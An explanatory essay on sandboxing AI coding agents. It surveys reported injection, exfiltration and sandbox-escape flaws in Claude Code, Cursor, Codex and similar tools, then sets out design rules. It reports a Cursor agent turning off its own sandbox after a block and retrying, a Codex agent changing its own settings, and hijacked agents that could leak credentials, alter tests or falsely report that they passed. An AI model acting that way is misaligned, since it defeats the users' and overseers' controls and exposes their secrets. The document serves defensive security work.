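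Anthropic concluded that an allowlist grants capabilities, because allowing a site allows everything a program can do there. It added a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the token issued to the agent's virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. This fix depended on knowing which account the agent should be using, because the user's requests could not be distinguished from the attacker's by destination alone.

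Any site where people can store files, post comments or send messages creates the same risk. Anthropic's documentation gives github.com as an example, and the agents that leaked keys through GitHub comments used this route. The web version of Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's servers, handles the problem for code changes by keeping the GitHub token outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, a separate service adds the token only after checking that the change goes to the permitted branch of the repository.

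An agent can leak small amounts of data even through a site that accepts no uploads. If an attacker can see which of 1,024 software packages an agent downloads, each download can reveal log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so 24 downloads could leak a 240-bit key. A company can reduce this risk by having the agent download from an internal copy of the packages, whose logs outsiders can't see.

### What Claude Code's sandbox does by default

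Anthropic's documentation, as of October 2026, describes a sandbox that restricts file writes and network connections fairly strictly but is permissive about file reads. The user has to turn it on.

| Question | Default | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sandbox run? | Only if the user turns it on | An organisation can require it |
| What if it can't start? | Commands run without it | Claude Code refuses to start |
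| What can a command read? | Almost the whole disk, including files that hold credentials | Block files outside the project, or block particular credentials |
| What can it change? | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Block particular paths |
| Which sites can it reach? | None until someone approves them | Refuse unlisted sites without asking |
| Can a blocked command run again outside the sandbox? | Yes, usually after approval | Turn off such retries |

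With these defaults, a hijacked agent's command can read the user's cloud credentials, and only the network limit stops it from sending them off the machine. If even one approved site accepts uploads, the command can leak the credentials through it.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Its built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so blocking a file in the sandbox doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. To put a single boundary around all of these, the user has to run Claude Code itself inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment.

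Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, which would reduce a session with 50 prompts to eight. That may make each prompt more effective, since testers in Anthropic's approval study caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. But the 84% doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped, and Anthropic's employees may work differently from its customers. Nobody appears to have tested whether people judge the remaining prompts any better.

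### The preview pane and the built-in browsers

Several of the failures reported in 2026 occurred in parts of the product that displayed files or web pages, which the sandbox for shell commands did not cover.

Claude Code's desktop app has a preview pane that automatically displays HTML files that Claude reads or edits. Researchers at the security company Noma found that a file disguised as a test report could run a script in the pane, read credentials elsewhere on the disk and send them out. The user only had to ask Claude to review or edit the report. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that the attack, called SneakPeek, got past three protections meant to block scripts, isolate the displayed page from other content and restrict which files it could load. Anthropic rated the attack's severity 8.7 out of 10.

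The protections failed because the pane opened large files differently from small ones. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* explains that files under 256 KB loaded with a rule against scripts, but the app saved larger files to disk and opened them by a route where neither that rule nor the file restriction worked. Anthropic's first fix blocked direct file reading, but the researchers got around it with a background script. Noma reported the flaw on July 4, 2026, and the complete fix came on August 17 in version 1.30096.1 (Blanco, 2026).

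Forever Security found flaws in the built-in browsers of five coding tools. An ordinary browser stops web pages from running commands on the computer, local files from reading other files, and pages from choosing what the address bar shows. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that the vendors had relaxed their browsers' restrictions so that the AI could preview projects and read open pages, and that one of these protections failed in each product.

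| Product | What an attacker could do | Vendor's response | State on October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run a command after the user pressed one key | Never replied to the researchers | Fixed October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address above a fake login page | Fixed the flaw before Forever reported it | Fixed October 13 |
| Claude Desktop | Read files across the disk after one click | Anthropic declined Forever's report but accepted one from Noma, filed a day later | No longer listed as open |
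| VS Code | Read files across the disk after one click | Microsoft declined the report | Not fixed |
| Codex | Read files across the disk after one click | OpenAI had not answered the July 27 report | Not fixed |

Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted a displayed file to its project folder, but the restriction didn't cover background scripts that the file started. Codex had no such restriction. Noma's second report may have concerned the same weakness in Claude Desktop, since its bypass of Anthropic's fix also used a background script. If so, Anthropic declined one company's report of the weakness on the ground that the user had trusted the project, then soon accepted another company's report of it.

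Making the model more resistant to injection would do little against the file-reading attacks, because the script ran in the browser and did not depend on the model following it. The fix has to apply the same file-access limit to everything that can open a project's files, regardless of the files' size or which part of the product displays them.

### The network sandbox

Two reported flaws in Claude Code's network limit each let commands reach sites that the user had not allowed. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one in which the sandbox didn't properly enforce any limit if the list of allowed sites was empty. A user who wanted to block every connection could therefore end up blocking none. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite, which is to deny access by default. Anthropic fixed the flaw on November 26, 2025.

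Aonan Guan found the other flaw, in which the filter and the operating system read the same site name differently. The filter matched the name's ending to an allowed site, but the operating system stopped reading before that ending and connected to the attacker's site. Such a check is safe only if the program that makes the connection interprets the name exactly as the filter does.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes the dispute that followed. Guan says the flaw existed from the sandbox's release on October 20, 2025, until version 2.1.90 in April. Anthropic says it found the flaw itself and shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on March 31, three days before Guan reported it. By either account, the flaw lasted more than five months.

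Guan's main complaint is about disclosure, because Anthropic gave this flaw no public identifier and didn't mention it in the release notes. The flaw with the empty list did get an identifier, but it was for a library that Claude Code uses and that few of its users would recognise. If its dates are right, Anthropic's reply settles who found the flaw first, but not whether Anthropic should have told users. Companies that had relied on the limit needed to know it had failed, because installing the update doesn't secure credentials that may already have leaked.

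### Files that lead out of the sandbox

A project folder can contain a symbolic link, which looks like a file but leads to another file elsewhere on the disk. In July 2026 the security company Wiz showed that six coding assistants followed such links out of the project. The user approved a request to edit what looked like a harmless settings file, but the assistant changed a login or startup file. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports no sign that anyone has used the method in a real attack.

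Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the problem but had no fix when Wiz published its findings. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Windsurf changed the file before showing its approval buttons, so the user could only undo the change.

Anthropic told Wiz that the attack was "outside our threat model" because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. That defence is weak because the approval prompt had named the wrong file, even though Claude's reasoning had identified the real target in Wiz's test. Anthropic also says it had shipped a warning about such links in early February, before Wiz's report, as routine hardening. ITPro dates the warning to around the time that Wiz went public, and reports that versions from 2.1.173 onwards work out where a link leads. According to Anthropic's account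 of Cowork's design, the software has to follow the link before it checks whether the path is allowed.

An agent can also escape its sandbox without breaking any file rule. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) tested Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something in its project that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load. Code editors, for example, read project files to decide which version of a programming language to use. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches, while Google lowered the severity of the two findings about its products.

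These results show that the sandbox's real boundary includes the agent's process and every program that trusts what the agent writes. An agent's vendor can patch individual cases, but it controls few of the many programs on a developer's computer that read project files.

### Design rules

The settings that define a sandbox must be somewhere the agent can't write. Help Net Security reported that a planted file led Codex to change its own settings for the whole computer. Anthropic's sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's settings files, hooks and skills, even in folders where commands can otherwise write. Users who turn off the sandbox's file restrictions entirely also lose this protection. The harness must also ignore a new project's settings until the user has decided to trust the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before Claude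 Code had asked the user whether to trust the project.

The agent must not be able to turn off the sandbox. In Forever's test of Cursor, the sandbox blocked the attacker's command, and the agent then turned off the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. An agent can do this without further help from the attacker if it treats a blocked command as an obstacle to its task. Help Net Security notes that the attack didn't work every time.

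Claude Code officially allows this escape because some legitimate tools don't work inside the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may ask to run it again outside. A standing rule that approves the command also approves the retry, so the user may never see a prompt. Anthropic's strict mode turns off these retries but still lets commands on a separate list run outside the sandbox. Deng and colleagues found that OpenClaw users can disable its sandbox in the settings. It is reasonable for a user to do this deliberately, provided the agent can't change the setting itself.

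Secrets should be kept outside the sandbox. A credential broker keeps them out of tool calls, and Claude Code can do something similar for shell commands by giving them a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key only in requests to approved sites. As with a broker, a hijacked command can still misuse the key at those sites. Willison has released software for a related design, in which the agent runs outside the sandbox and sends only its code inside. The software also includes an allowlist and can replace credentials.

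The owner should discard the environment after each task. Anthropic's chat containers last for one session, so a malicious program or altered startup file disappears with them. This works only if the attacker's changes can't carry over through a shared cache, like Cline's, or a memory file that the next session loads.

Owners also need to test the boundary from inside by having the agent attempt harmless actions that the rules should block. In 2026, some supposedly isolated test environments reached live systems because they were misconfigured. Reading the settings is not enough to catch problems like the empty allowlist bug, where the settings were right but the software applied them wrongly.

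Anthropic reports that standard components such as hypervisors held up, while the software it had written around them failed. This is one company's account of its own products, but it is consistent with the flaws in the preview pane and the network filter, and it is a good reason to keep custom parts few and simple.

### The bug-fixing agent in a sandbox

The fictional company has already moved its tests to a machine with no cloud role and no stored secrets. It now replaces that machine with a new virtual machine for each bug report. The virtual machine contains a copy of the repository and the tools to run the tests. It can connect only to an internal copy of the required software packages and to the broker that opens draft pull requests. When the agent finishes, the company keeps the proposed change and deletes everything else.

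If a malicious issue hijacks the agent, the attacker can no longer contact outside servers directly, which removes the link from the test machine to the internet in the company's graph of what each part can control. Any program the attacker installs lasts only until the task ends, so the attacker can't return through that machine when the agent handles the next issue.

The agent can still leak private source code through the broker by putting it in the description of a public pull request. The broker could refuse descriptions above a certain length or hold them for review, but it can't reliably detect private code, especially if the attacker has the agent reword or encode it.

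The test results are unreliable too, because a hijacked agent can change the tests or falsely report that they passed. The company should rerun the original tests in a second, clean environment. That environment needs the same limits as the first, since it runs code that a stranger may have influenced.

A person then reviews the proposed change. If she downloads it and opens it in her usual editor, the editor may run code from the project, as Cohen and colleagues found, and that code runs with her access. She can avoid this by reading the change on a web page or opening it in another disposable machine.

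Suppose the change fixes the reported crash but also weakens a password check in the same file. The agent has read only what it needed, changed only the repository and contacted only approved addresses. No file or network rule could have blocked the harmful edit while allowing the fix, because the fix required permission to change that file.
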